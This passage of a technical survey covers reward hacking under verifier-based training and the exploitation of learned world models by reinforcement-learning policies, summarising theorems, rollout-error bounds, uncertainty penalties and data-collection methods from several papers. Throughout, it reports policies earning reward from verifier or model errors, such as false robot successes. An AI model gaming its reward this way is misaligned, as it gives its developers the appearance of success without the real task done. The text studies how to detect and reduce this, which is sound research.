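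The bounds also limit only the size of a change, so the policy can still move towards hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no regularisation based only on the policy, a fixed reference and the verifier's records can always reduce accepted errors without losing correct responses.

In their argument, the verifier accepts two groups of responses, A and B. In one possible world A is correct and B is wrong, and in the other the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the training records, penalty and updates are also the same. An update that makes B rarer without making A rarer therefore reduces errors in the first world but reduces correct responses in the second.

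Pulling a policy back towards its reference can undo progress. If the reference splits its accepted responses evenly between correct answers and hacks, and training has moved the split to 70–30 in favour of correct answers, restoring the original ratio increases hacking. In a small simulated task, the probability of hacks still rose under a penalty on the size of the reward gradient.

The theorem concerns a guarantee across every possible division of accepted responses into right and wrong. A penalty can still work on a particular task, and the results in the five environments show that it often does. It works when the base policy favours good behaviour. The verifier's rewards can't establish this because it depends on which accepted responses are correct, so checking it takes audits. To be 95% confident that a base policy produces an exploit less than once in 10,000 responses, a developer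 would need to audit about 30,000 random responses and find no exploits. At that rate, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would produce the exploit in less than 1% of responses to prompts like those audited.

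## How policies exploit a learned world model

A policy trained in an inaccurate simulation can earn undeserved reward even when the reward function is correct. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a banana is on a plate, which is what its designer wants. If a clumsy grab lifts the banana in simulation but would let the real one slip, the policy earns the reward in simulation and fails in reality.

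A world model is a learned simulation of this kind. Training a policy inside one, often called training in imagination, usually goes as follows:

1. Collect rollouts in the real environment and record each state, action and next state.
2. Fit the world model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Start from a recorded state and let the policy choose an action. The world model predicts the next state, the policy chooses its next action from that prediction, and so on.
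4. Score the predicted states and update the policy.

Steps 3 and 4 can run many thousands of times without wearing out a robot. But they don't check the model's predictions against reality, so a policy that earns reward from a prediction error keeps earning it until someone collects new data. Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well because of such errors.

### When a model reverses a ranking

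*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a reversal in the ranking of two policies, similar to the reversal Skalse and colleagues used for reward functions. A world model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies where one has a higher average total reward in the real environment but the other has a higher average total reward in the model.

For example, a careful grip might succeed 60% of the time in reality and a fast grab 30%. A model that predicts 65% for the grip and 90% for the grab ranks the worse action higher. If the model instead predicted 90% for the grip and 60% for the grab, it would overrate both by 30 points, but picking the action with the higher prediction would still be correct.

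The main theorem mirrors Skalse's. Under the same conditions on the environment and the set of policies, a world model is exploitable unless the policies rank in the same order in the model as in the real environment, or all have the same value in one of the two.

Skalse's proof doesn't apply to learned world models because total reward is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. As with two reward functions, a reversal exists wherever the real and predicted values have different directions of steepest increase. If the directions agree throughout even a small region of policies, the polynomial form implies that the two rankings agree everywhere. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies therefore doesn't rule out reversals.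 As with reward hacking, the theorem doesn't establish that a reversal is large or that training will find it.

Any instance of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. The construction keeps the real dynamics and the two policies that the model ranks wrongly, and adds a second reward. For each state and action, this reward equals how often the worse policy visits that pair minus how often the better one does, with later visits discounted. The worse policy scores higher on the second reward and lower on the original one, so the two rewards are hackable.

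The reverse construction, which uses errors in a world model to reproduce the difference between two reward functions, can fail. Suppose one function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue button, regardless of the state. The two functions give opposite rankings of a policy that always presses red and one that always presses blue. Errors in a world model can't reverse a ranking this way, because mispredicting what happens after a press doesn't change how often each policy presses the rewarded button.

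A finite set of policies nearly always guarantees that a different but safe reward function exists, but it does not guarantee the same for world models. The paper's counterexample has two states, with one rewarded action in each, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. These policies rank in the same order under every possible world model, so no model can be both different and safe. The example rules out a general guarantee but does not show a policy exploiting a model. Whether some simple condition would restore a guarantee is an open question.

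### The safe horizon

Very small reversals rarely matter, so the paper also defines ε-exploitation, in which both disagreements must be larger than ε. Whether this can happen depends on two quantities. The first, δ, is the largest error in the model's predicted probability of any set of next states, across all states and actions. The second is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps.

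If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible while the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11.

The paper proves that this limit is exact with an example that can be illustrated by a robot earning 1 per step until it breaks down. In reality, action A is safe and action B breaks the robot 1% of the time, but the model has the two swapped. With an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A is really worth 11, and always choosing B is worth 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. The model gives the opposite values, so the reversal is exactly 1. With an effective horizon of 101, A is worth 101 and B only 50.5, so a policy optimized in the model loses half of the available reward.

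| Worst model error, δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest possible reversal at a horizon of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 91.8 |
| 1% | 11 | 50.5 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 9.2 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 1.0 |

A model has to become about 100 times more accurate to support a horizon ten times as long.

The formula is hard to apply to large models because δ is a worst case. If the prediction is completely wrong for even one state and action, δ equals 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps. A video model of a kitchen almost certainly has such cases. Actual reversals can also be much smaller than the bound. In one of the paper's three-state examples, δ was 0.81 and the bound allowed a reversal of 8.79, but the largest reversal among the policies considered was 0.66.

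Shortening the horizon makes the model's ranking of policies by near-term reward more reliable, but the best policy over 11 steps may perform poorly over 1,000.

### Longer rollouts and more rollouts

"More imagination" can mean longer imagined rollouts or a larger number of them, and these carry different risks.

Length lets errors compound, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound for models of networks whose nodes might be software agents, tools or tasks. Suppose one step multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds at most η of new error. A rollout that starts from an exact state then has an error after k steps of at most

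η(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

The table uses η = 0.01. (At L = 1, the errors simply add up.)

| L | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

L has little effect on a prediction over three steps, but over 50 steps it determines whether the prediction is usable. Real errors need not follow the bound, however. Song and Cai estimated the amplification factor for seven network shapes, and the shape with by far the largest factor had the smallest median error after 32 steps. Still, five of their 21 baseline runs diverged, including all three on one shape.

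Errors grow with prediction length in video models too. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a video world model for robots and compared its predictions with recordings, using a standard measure of how different two images look. The average difference was 0.047 over 128 frames, 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512.

Drawing more rollouts from a learned world model increases the risk of exploitation when a planner selects among them. A planner that simulates many action sequences and carries out the highest-scoring one is doing best-of-N, with the world model's errors in place of the verifier's. Suppose one random sequence in 10,000 leads to a false success. A planner that scores 5 sequences has a 0.05% chance of including one, while a planner that scores 3,072 has a 26% chance, and it faces this risk again at every time step. Keeping the sequences short doesn't prevent this if the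 error lies one step away from a real state. Extra rollouts don't make any single rollout less accurate, and if they only serve to estimate the value of a fixed policy, they give a more precise estimate of what the model predicts, right or wrong.

### Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties

An early remedy was to keep imagined rollouts short. In 2019, Janner and colleagues introduced branched rollouts in model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The algorithm runs the policy in the real environment, stores every transition, and periodically refits the world model to the stored data. It then picks stored states, runs the current policy from each for a few imagined steps, and trains the policy on the results. To practise the 800th step of a task, the policy can start from a real state near step 800, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole path there.

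Short rollouts can still lead into states that the data cover poorly. This is a particular problem in offline training, where the policy learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data to check the model's predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) summarises two methods from 2020 that make the policy pessimistic about such states. Both rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, commonly from the disagreement among several models fitted to the same data.

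The first, MOPO, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

With λ = 1, a step with a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 4 is worth 1, less than the 1.5 for a familiar step with a predicted reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The second method, MOReL, ends the rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold, so the policy collects no reward after that point. Both methods can also keep a policy away from good behaviour that is missing from the data. Neither helps when all the models make the same mistake, a weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles of reward models.

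In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) try to make long rollouts usable by separating two sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions, which are randomness in the environment and gaps in what the model has learned. Researchers commonly pick a model at random from an ensemble at each step and sample from its prediction. This mixes the two sources, so imagined states spread out faster than real ones.

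The Infoprop method treats the sampled prediction as a noisy reading of the true next state. Suppose the environment's own noise has variance 1 and disagreement among the models adds another 1. The usual method samples the next state with variance 2. Infoprop moves the sample halfway back towards the ensemble's average prediction, which reduces the variance to 0.5, and then adds fresh noise of variance 0.5, which brings the total to 1, the same as the environment's. The variance of the fresh noise measures how much the models' disagreement has obscured the true state, and Infoprop converts it into an information loss in bits.

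A rollout stops when its information loss exceeds either of two limits. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of the loss on real transitions. The limit for the whole rollout is 100 times the 1st percentile, which allows roughly 100 very accurate steps or far fewer doubtful ones.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO, and the imagined states stayed closer to the real ones. Across several simulated robots, Infoprop learned considerably faster than MBPO and matched or beat a newer method that adapts rollout length. Its rollouts were no longer than that method's on a four-legged robot, and training was unstable on a humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting in the part of the system that estimates future reward, so better imagined data did not guarantee a better policy. The method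 also assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is right wherever its members roughly agree, so an error shared by the members would pass both limits.

### A planner that looks three steps ahead

A planner can optimise directly against a world model without exploiting it. The planner in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes five three-step action sequences from a policy. A world model predicts the rewards over those steps, and a learned value function estimates the rewards after them. The planner adjusts each sequence once in the direction that most increases the predicted total, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting real state. It also subtracts a small penalty when several value functions disagree.

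This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per time step. MPPI, a widely used planner that samples action sequences at random and refines them, takes 9,216 in the same setting because it evaluates 512 sequences over three steps in each of six rounds.

Spieler and Behnke tested the planner on 24 simulated control tasks with models from BMPC, an existing system that normally plans with MPPI. Replacing MPPI raised the mean score by 20.5%. These scores are returns from the task environments, so the planner was finding better actions, not just higher predicted returns. If it had been exploiting the value functions heavily, removing the uncertainty penalty should have lowered scores. In a test on four tasks, removing the penalty made little difference on three, including a humanoid running task where the score went from 531 to 524. On the fourth, pressing a button, success rose from 67% to 100%,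 though with only three random seeds. Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's small effect to BMPC's relatively accurate value estimates.

The short horizon probably helped, as did planning again from a real state at every step. Longer horizons made performance worse on some tasks, and Spieler and Behnke suggest this may be because the model makes errors beyond the length used in training. But predicting only three steps doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the value function estimates the reward from the rest of the task and can be wrong too.

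Searching many candidates did no obvious harm here either. With models from another system, TD-MPC2, the policy alone averaged 367 on one group of tasks, the five-sequence planner 433, and MPPI 657. When a model is good enough over a short horizon, the benefit of searching widely can outweigh the harm from the model errors that the search finds.

### False successes in video world models

Robot training has moved towards much longer imagined rollouts. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their world models are adapted video generators that predict what the camera would show next. Jiang and colleagues describe the typical failure, in which the predicted video shows a successful grasp, so training reinforces actions that fail on the real robot.

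Their system, WoVR, trains policies with GRPO on imagined rollouts and tries to limit such false successes in three ways:

- The video model always receives the first real frame along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Training adds slight noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to cope with its own imperfect output.
- Some rollouts start from real frames recorded just before the point where the policy tends to fail. This is close to the idea of branched rollouts.
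- After a first round of training, the researchers collect real rollouts with the improved policy and refit the world model.

A small image classifier judges from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded. The reward can therefore be wrong either because the video is wrong or because the classifier misclassifies it.

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and on two real robot arms. In LIBERO, every reinforcement learning method had 2,500 rollouts from the task environment per group of tasks. One baseline trained directly on these rollouts, and another, WMPO, trained in a video world model without special protection against the model's errors. The table gives average success rates.

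| Training | LIBERO, starting from one demonstration per task | LIBERO, starting from all demonstrations | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| GRPO without a world model | 44.6% | 89.7% | not tested | not tested |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

The difference was clearest on LIBERO's longest tasks. Starting from one demonstration, WMPO stayed at the imitation policy's 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. The real-robot figures come from 30 attempts at each of three tasks per arm.

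The training curves show that, before the world model was refitted, success in imagination could keep rising while success in the task environment lagged behind, which is the mismatch that exploitation would produce. Refitting brought the two closer together. But the protective measures, special starting frames and refitting, account for a minority of the gain over imitation. On two groups of tasks, the full system averaged 82.5%, compared with 50.0% for imitation. It averaged 79.7% without the special starting frames and 77.5% without the refit but with the same amount of data.

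Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the world model fixed and reduce the reward for doubtful predictions. They replayed recorded actions in a video world model and compared the predicted frames with the real ones on appearance, depth, motion and image quality. From these comparisons they trained a second model to give each short clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, without needing the real frames. The reward R then becomes

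(1 − αH) · R.

On 50 human-labelled clips, the detector scored a randomly chosen hallucinated clip above a randomly chosen faithful one 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone ranked the pair correctly 31% of the time, worse than chance, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction.

The discount's effect depends on the other rollouts in the group, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. With α = 0.3, the main setting, and a single reward per rollout for simplicity, a false success with H = 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1. If the other seven rollouts in its group fail, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount, and the false success still gets the full advantage of +2.47. If one of those seven is instead a genuine success with H = 0.1, it gets +1.86 and the false success gets +1.34, whereas both would get +1.62 without the discount. The method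 can favour reliable successes over doubtful ones, but it can't stop training from reinforcing a false success when every other rollout in the group fails.

Chen and colleagues compared it with WMPO and with their own version of WoVR, which left out the refitting. The last two columns give successes in 20 attempts on a real humanoid robot.

| Method | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Average | Tissue into box | Headphones onto stand |
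|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% | 15 | 12 |
| WMPO | 67.8% | 54.6% | 48.0% | 56.8% | not tested | not tested |
| WoVR without refitting | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% | 16 | 13 |
| HaWMPO | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% | 17 | 15 |

The evidence that HaWMPO outperforms WoVR is fairly weak. HaWMPO did worse on the goal tasks, although a stronger discount of α = 1 raised its result to 66.2%. On the real robot, it had one more success than WoVR on one task and two more on the other. Jiang and colleagues had also reported much better results for WoVR without refitting, including 76.2% on the object tasks. Chen and colleagues stopped all training at 200 steps, which may explain some of the difference.

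### Repairing the model with preferences

Penalties and discounts leave the world model's errors in place. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead try to correct these errors by asking people which of two predicted transitions is more realistic. People can often see that an object has passed through a wall even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves.

Asking people which rollout is more realistic, rather than which does better at the task, avoids reinforcing impossible behavior. For example, a maze policy that walks through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so someone judging task performance might prefer that rollout.

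The method borrows its mathematics from training reward models on preferences. Let ℓ be the log-probability that the world model gives to a sequence of transitions. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first sequence to the second is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))).

Suppose the world model assigns a probability of 0.2 to stopping at a wall and 0.8 to passing through it. For single transitions, the formula reduces to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), so the model predicts that 20% of people would call stopping more realistic. If the label marks stopping as more realistic, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

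Most randomly chosen comparisons concern transitions the model already predicts correctly. RENEW therefore starts more of its comparisons from states where an ensemble of models disagrees, and updates its choice of states after each round. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on simulated mazes with 1,600 comparisons, using a program that knew the true dynamics in place of human judges. The table gives the share of transitions the model predicted correctly.

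| Maze size | Before repair | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, random comparisons made the model's predictions worse than before, while RENEW improved them.

Learning dynamics from preferences takes a lot of data. When learning a model from scratch, the basic method needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of ordinary training on 1,000 observed transitions. The method therefore makes most sense where real transitions are dangerous or impossible to collect. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement also tends to miss errors that all the models share.

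Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, but did not train policies in the repaired models to test whether repair reduces exploitation. In the 10 × 10 maze, the repaired model still predicted about 3% of transitions incorrectly, and a single wall that is wrongly passable in the model may be enough for a policy to find an impossible shortcut.

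## Which rollouts to collect when training a world model

If a robot can safely try an action whose outcome is in doubt, one attempt shows the result, and nobody has to compare predicted transitions by eye. The remaining problem is choosing which actions to try. Real rollouts are slow and sometimes dangerous, and a policy that repeats what it already does well provides little new information for training the world model.

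### Why breadth helps here

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid to reach a charger. A route around the edge takes 12 steps. A corridor would take only 4, but a locked door blocks it halfway. Every recorded rollout follows the edge, so the world model has no data on this corridor and predicts, from other corridors, that the robot can drive through. If reaching the charger is worth 1 and each step multiplies that by 0.9, the model assigns a value of 0.28 to the edge route and 0.66 to the corridor, whose true value is 0.

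The planner now compares the edge route with some random four-step plans and carries out whichever plan the model scores highest. With four directions at each step, one random plan in 256 follows the corridor. The planner gets stuck at the door 4% of the time when it samples 10 random plans and 98% of the time when it samples 1,000.

Wide sampling has the opposite effect during data collection. If the robot had turned into the corridor in 1% of its real rollouts, 500 rollouts would almost certainly have included an attempt. A model that learned from that attempt would predict the door, and a search over 1,000 plans would no longer fail there. Collecting 10,000 more rollouts along the edge would not have corrected the error.

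In the reinforcement learning covered in earlier sections, training makes a behaviour more likely if the verifier rewards it, so errors that the verifier accepts become more common. A world model instead learns to predict what happens next, and the correct answer comes from the real environment. A collision with the door is therefore as useful an example as a successful crossing, and recording the collision doesn't make the robot more likely to repeat it.

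### Errors gather where data are thin

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested whether real models fail in this way. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, with every action and reward recorded. They trained a 350-million-parameter video world model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other 10 as unseen tasks.

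They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but differs from what would really happen, and they distinguish three kinds. The model may reconstruct the starting image incorrectly, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. It may predict a likely future that doesn't depend on the robot's action. Or the rollout may drift into an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. Maps of the errors in four tasks showed that they were concentrated in positions that were rare in the training data.

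Three signals, all available while the model runs, helped to predict these failures:

- The model turns its predicted state into an image and encodes that image again. A large change suggests that the prediction is unlike anything it can represent well.
- The model produces each prediction in several refinement steps. If the result is still moving in the later steps, the context and action have not determined it well.
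- The model makes the same prediction from several random starting points. Wide disagreement suggests that longer rollouts will diverge.

Fast scenes inflate all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with prediction error. The signals also identified failures better than the number of frames recorded for the task did, so the amount of data is a poor measure of what it covers.

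Hansen and Wang first tried rebalancing the existing data. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the total and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%, so random sampling rarely drew frames from the short tasks. They continued training for 30,000 steps while sampling every task equally often. This made predicted rollouts 0.88 decibels more accurate on a standard image measure and more responsive to the chosen action. It didn't improve predictions on the 10 new tasks, because rebalancing can't add situations that nobody recorded.

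These results support the claim that coverage matters, but they don't show that it explains every hallucination. Rarely visited states may also be harder to predict, and all the tasks were simulated.

### The same number of rollouts from two policies

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, varied the policy that collected the data while keeping the amount of data fixed. They trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations and found that, late in training, a policy often became more reliable from some starting positions but could no longer succeed from others.

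An average success rate can hide this loss. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting positions, and another always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Both average 50%. With ten attempts from each position, the first policy almost certainly succeeds at least once from each, while the second still succeeds from only one. Sun and colleagues measure coverage by this success rate over repeated attempts.

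They then trained pairs of world models on two simulated tasks, threading and tidying away a mug. Both models in each pair trained on the same 200 demonstrations. One model also had 1,000 rollouts from an earlier policy with higher coverage, and the other had 1,000 from the final policy. They kept failed rollouts in both sets. The model with the earlier policy's rollouts had lower error on both tasks at every prediction length. Two steps ahead, its error was 0.1033 versus 0.1059 on threading, and 0.1275 versus 0.1291 on tidying away the mug.

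Those gaps are only 2.5% and 1.2%, so variation between training runs could account for part of them. The gap was larger in a test on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. On a measure of how different two images look, with 200 rollouts from each policy, the predicted frames differed from the real ones by 0.112 for the earlier policy's data and 0.120 for the final policy's. However, the earlier policy also succeeded more often on single attempts there, so coverage wasn't the only difference. Sun and colleagues didn't train policies inside these world models, so it's unclear whether the better predictions would have reduced exploitation.

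### Random actions and play

The simplest way to widen coverage is to act at random. This takes little effort and needs no expert, but random actions rarely reach interesting states. A robot arm moving at random seldom picks anything up, so its rollouts contain little data about what happens when an object slips.

Hansen and Wang compared random actions with other sources by collecting 50 rollouts per task and adapting their model to the 10 new tasks. The middle column of the table compares the model's predicted rollouts with repeating the last frame, and a negative number means the model did worse. The last column gives the average score of a planner that used the model.

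| New data | Prediction gain (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Robot takes no action | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Seeking likely hallucinations | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All five sources together | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Training on data from random actions made the predicted images much more accurate, but the planner scored lower than with no new data. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, expert data led to better planning than random data, although image accuracy was nearly the same, probably because the expert visits the states that a successful plan must pass through.

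*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) varies its rollouts more purposefully, through robot play. A vision-language model generates an instruction from an image of the table, such as "push the object forward", and a robot policy tries to carry it out. Unusual wording often changes the policy's behaviour, which adds variety. The system can run for eight hours without supervision, including overnight. When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the vision-language model instructs the policy to bring it back.

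Yin and colleagues compared six hours of this play with six hours each of human demonstrations and human play. They tested the resulting video models on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The numbers measure how different the predicted and real images look, so lower is better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
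| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

The three six-hour models predicted successes about equally well, but the one trained on robot play was clearly better at predicting failures. The models trained on human data most often erred by showing a success that didn't happen. Demonstrations contain few failures, so they give a model few examples of bad grasps.

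Yin and colleagues took a policy that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations, trained it with reinforcement learning inside each world model, and tested the result on a real robot. Training in the play model raised real success rates by up to 65%. In the demonstration model, the policy learned to exploit failures that the model did not capture, and its real success rate fell. This is the most direct evidence here that narrow data lead to exploitation, although the full play dataset was also five times as large as the demonstration set.

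Training on human play, though it was varied, gave the worst predictions of how well 18 test policies would perform. Yin and colleagues suggest that people interacted with the objects in ways the policies never would. Robot play has other drawbacks. It needs a policy that is already fairly capable, produces many near-duplicates, and doesn't specifically target rare kinds of contact.

### Seeking uncertainty or counting what is missing

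A collector can avoid duplicates by gathering rollouts where the model is likely to be wrong. In 2020, Sekar and colleagues had an agent plan towards expected novelty. Hansen and Wang use a similar method, which simulates several action sequences, scores each by the first of the three warning signals, and carries out the one most likely to contain a hallucination. The same search would exploit errors in a finished model, but during data collection it finds them so that real data can correct them. As the earlier table shows, data collected this way led to better planning than data from random actions, and came close to expert data without requiring an expert.

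This rule's weakness is that it relies on the model's own estimate of where it is wrong. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) instead bases collection on how often each action appears in the data. Suppose there are 10,000 clips and 20 possible actions, and the designer wants each action to have at least a tenth of an equal share. An equal share is 500 clips, so each action needs at least 50. An action with 10 clips is 40 short, and one with none is 50 short. The rule collects new clips in proportion to these shortfalls.

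They tested several rules in a simulated task where a planner picks a push to move a block towards a target. In the original data, only 0.5% of clips departed from a default action. They used each rule to collect 300 new clips, then retrained the model. Regret measures how much worse the planner's choice is than the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

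| Rule for collecting 300 clips | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions with too few clips | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| Action that the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Situations where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More clips from the original policy | 0.38 |
| Actions from a planner kept close to the original policy | 0.41 |

Collecting rollouts where the model was uncertain did no better than collecting more of the same kind of data. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that generative models can be confident far from their training data. Hansen and Wang tested their warning signals mainly on tasks the model had trained on, where such signals are more likely to work. They compared the collection rule based on these signals with random actions, but not with a count-based rule.

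Equal sampling did almost as well as counting because nearly every action lacked data. The gap grew when some situations already had good coverage, and spreading the budget evenly across situations took 900 clips to match what Kim and colleagues' full method achieved with 600. Counting is harder for long rollouts because there are too many action sequences to count and someone has to decide which ones are similar enough to group.

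### Staging failures in advance

For a self-driving car, the missing examples are mostly crashes and near-crashes. These are too dangerous to explore on public roads, and recordings of competent drivers contain few of them. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates them in CARLA, a driving simulator.

They let 13 partly trained drivers make their own mistakes, sometimes with noise added to the controls. They also interfere with an expert driver, for example by keeping the throttle on when it would brake. They do this only while there is still time to stop, so the expert could still correct each staged mistake. Episodes continue until the simulator ends them, usually at a collision or another violation. At every step, the expert policy supplies the action it would have taken and an estimate of how good the situation is.

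The resulting dataset contains 22 million steps, or about 613 hours of simulated driving, with 30,566 collisions. In situations where the expert would brake for a hazard, drivers who braked collided within the next 1.6 seconds about half as often as those who didn't. A planner needs this comparison, and data can provide it only if some drivers don't brake.

The complete system reached a driving score of 0.80 on 76 test routes, where 1 means completing every route without an infraction. DreamerV3, an existing world-model method that Qu and colleagues trained on the same data, reached 0.82, and the difference was not significant. Both results suggest that the data are useful, but they don't measure how much the staged failures helped, because every condition in the main ablation used them.

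A later round of targeted collection gives a better indication. Only 2,896 of 21,287 analysed collisions involved a pedestrian, so Qu and colleagues collected 6.5 million more steps, many with pedestrians stepping into the car's path. After retraining, the car hit pedestrians 5.5 times per 100 km instead of 8.8, and other vehicles 16.0 times instead of 20.6. But it also became more hesitant and got stuck in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%. The overall driving score didn't improve significantly.

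This approach needs a good simulator and an expert that can judge any situation, including those the expert would never get into. It also misses failures that the weak drivers don't produce and the designers don't think to add.

### Going where the planner goes

Another option is to run the current policy or planner in the real environment, record what happens and retrain the world model. WoVR, the robot-training system from the previous section, did this when it refitted its video model. This method focuses data collection on the states that currently matter, and it can correct the model's overoptimism because acting on an overoptimistic prediction produces data that contradicts it. In the grid, the planner drives into the corridor, hits the door, and so collects the example that the model lacked.

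Collecting only where the planner goes doesn't correct the opposite mistake. If the corridor were open but the model predicted a door, the planner would keep to the edge and collect no data that could correct the prediction. This approach therefore tends to remove errors that a policy can exploit while leaving better options undiscovered.

SAFER adds a stage of this kind after its offline training. The planner drives for a million steps, or 27.8 hours, and each training batch is half new drives and half original data, which keeps the model from forgetting the original data. The driving score rose from 0.70 to 0.77, but the improvement appeared only in the four towns where the planner had practised and not in the other two, so the correction was mostly local.

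In Kim and colleagues' test, collecting the action that the model ranked best gave a regret of 0.34, lower than seeking uncertainty but higher than filling the gaps. A planner kept close to the original policy had the highest regret, 0.41. Staying close protects the policy from a bad model, but it also prevents the planner from collecting the data that would improve the model.

### Reweighting, more search and new data

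Collecting new data takes more resources than any other remedy, so it is useful to know when another would be enough. Kim and colleagues tested two alternatives on the same block-pushing task. Reweighting gives rare actions more influence in training, and a further version then shifts the weights towards the actions the planner chooses. More search means scoring more candidate actions before picking one.

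| Share of clips that depart from the default action | 0.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.72–0.73 | 0.25 |
| Reweighted towards rare actions | 0.72–0.73 | 0.17 |
| Reweighted towards the planner's actions | 0.72–0.73 | 0.14 |

When 5% of clips departed from the default, reweighting removed up to 44% of the regret. At 0.5%, it had no effect because there were too few such clips to emphasise, though it did help on two other tasks. Reweighting can also do harm when these clips are plentiful. When they made up a quarter of the data, reweighting alone raised average regret over four tasks from 0.13 to 0.17, since a few heavily weighted clips can make training noisier.

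The effect of more search followed a similar pattern. With 5% of clips, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for the model reweighted towards the planner's actions, and from 0.45 to 0.30 for the ordinary model. With 0.5% of clips, the same increase in candidates took the ordinary model's regret from 0.75 to 0.77.

Over-optimism explains why the extra candidates stopped helping. As with best-of-N, picking the highest score favours options whose value the model overestimates. Qu and colleagues give a short proof that this happens even if the model's errors average zero for every action. Let J*(a) be the true value of action a and e(a) the model's error, so that the planner sees J*(a) + e(a). If it picks â while the best action is a*, then

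J*(â) + e(â) ≥ J*(a*) + e(a*).

The error on a* averages zero, because a* doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Taking averages therefore gives

average e(â) ≥ average of [J*(a*) − J*(â)] ≥ 0.

On average, the model overestimates the value of the action the planner chooses by at least as much as that action's true value falls short of the best action's. Better data reduce this shortfall by making the model more accurate on the actions the planner compares.

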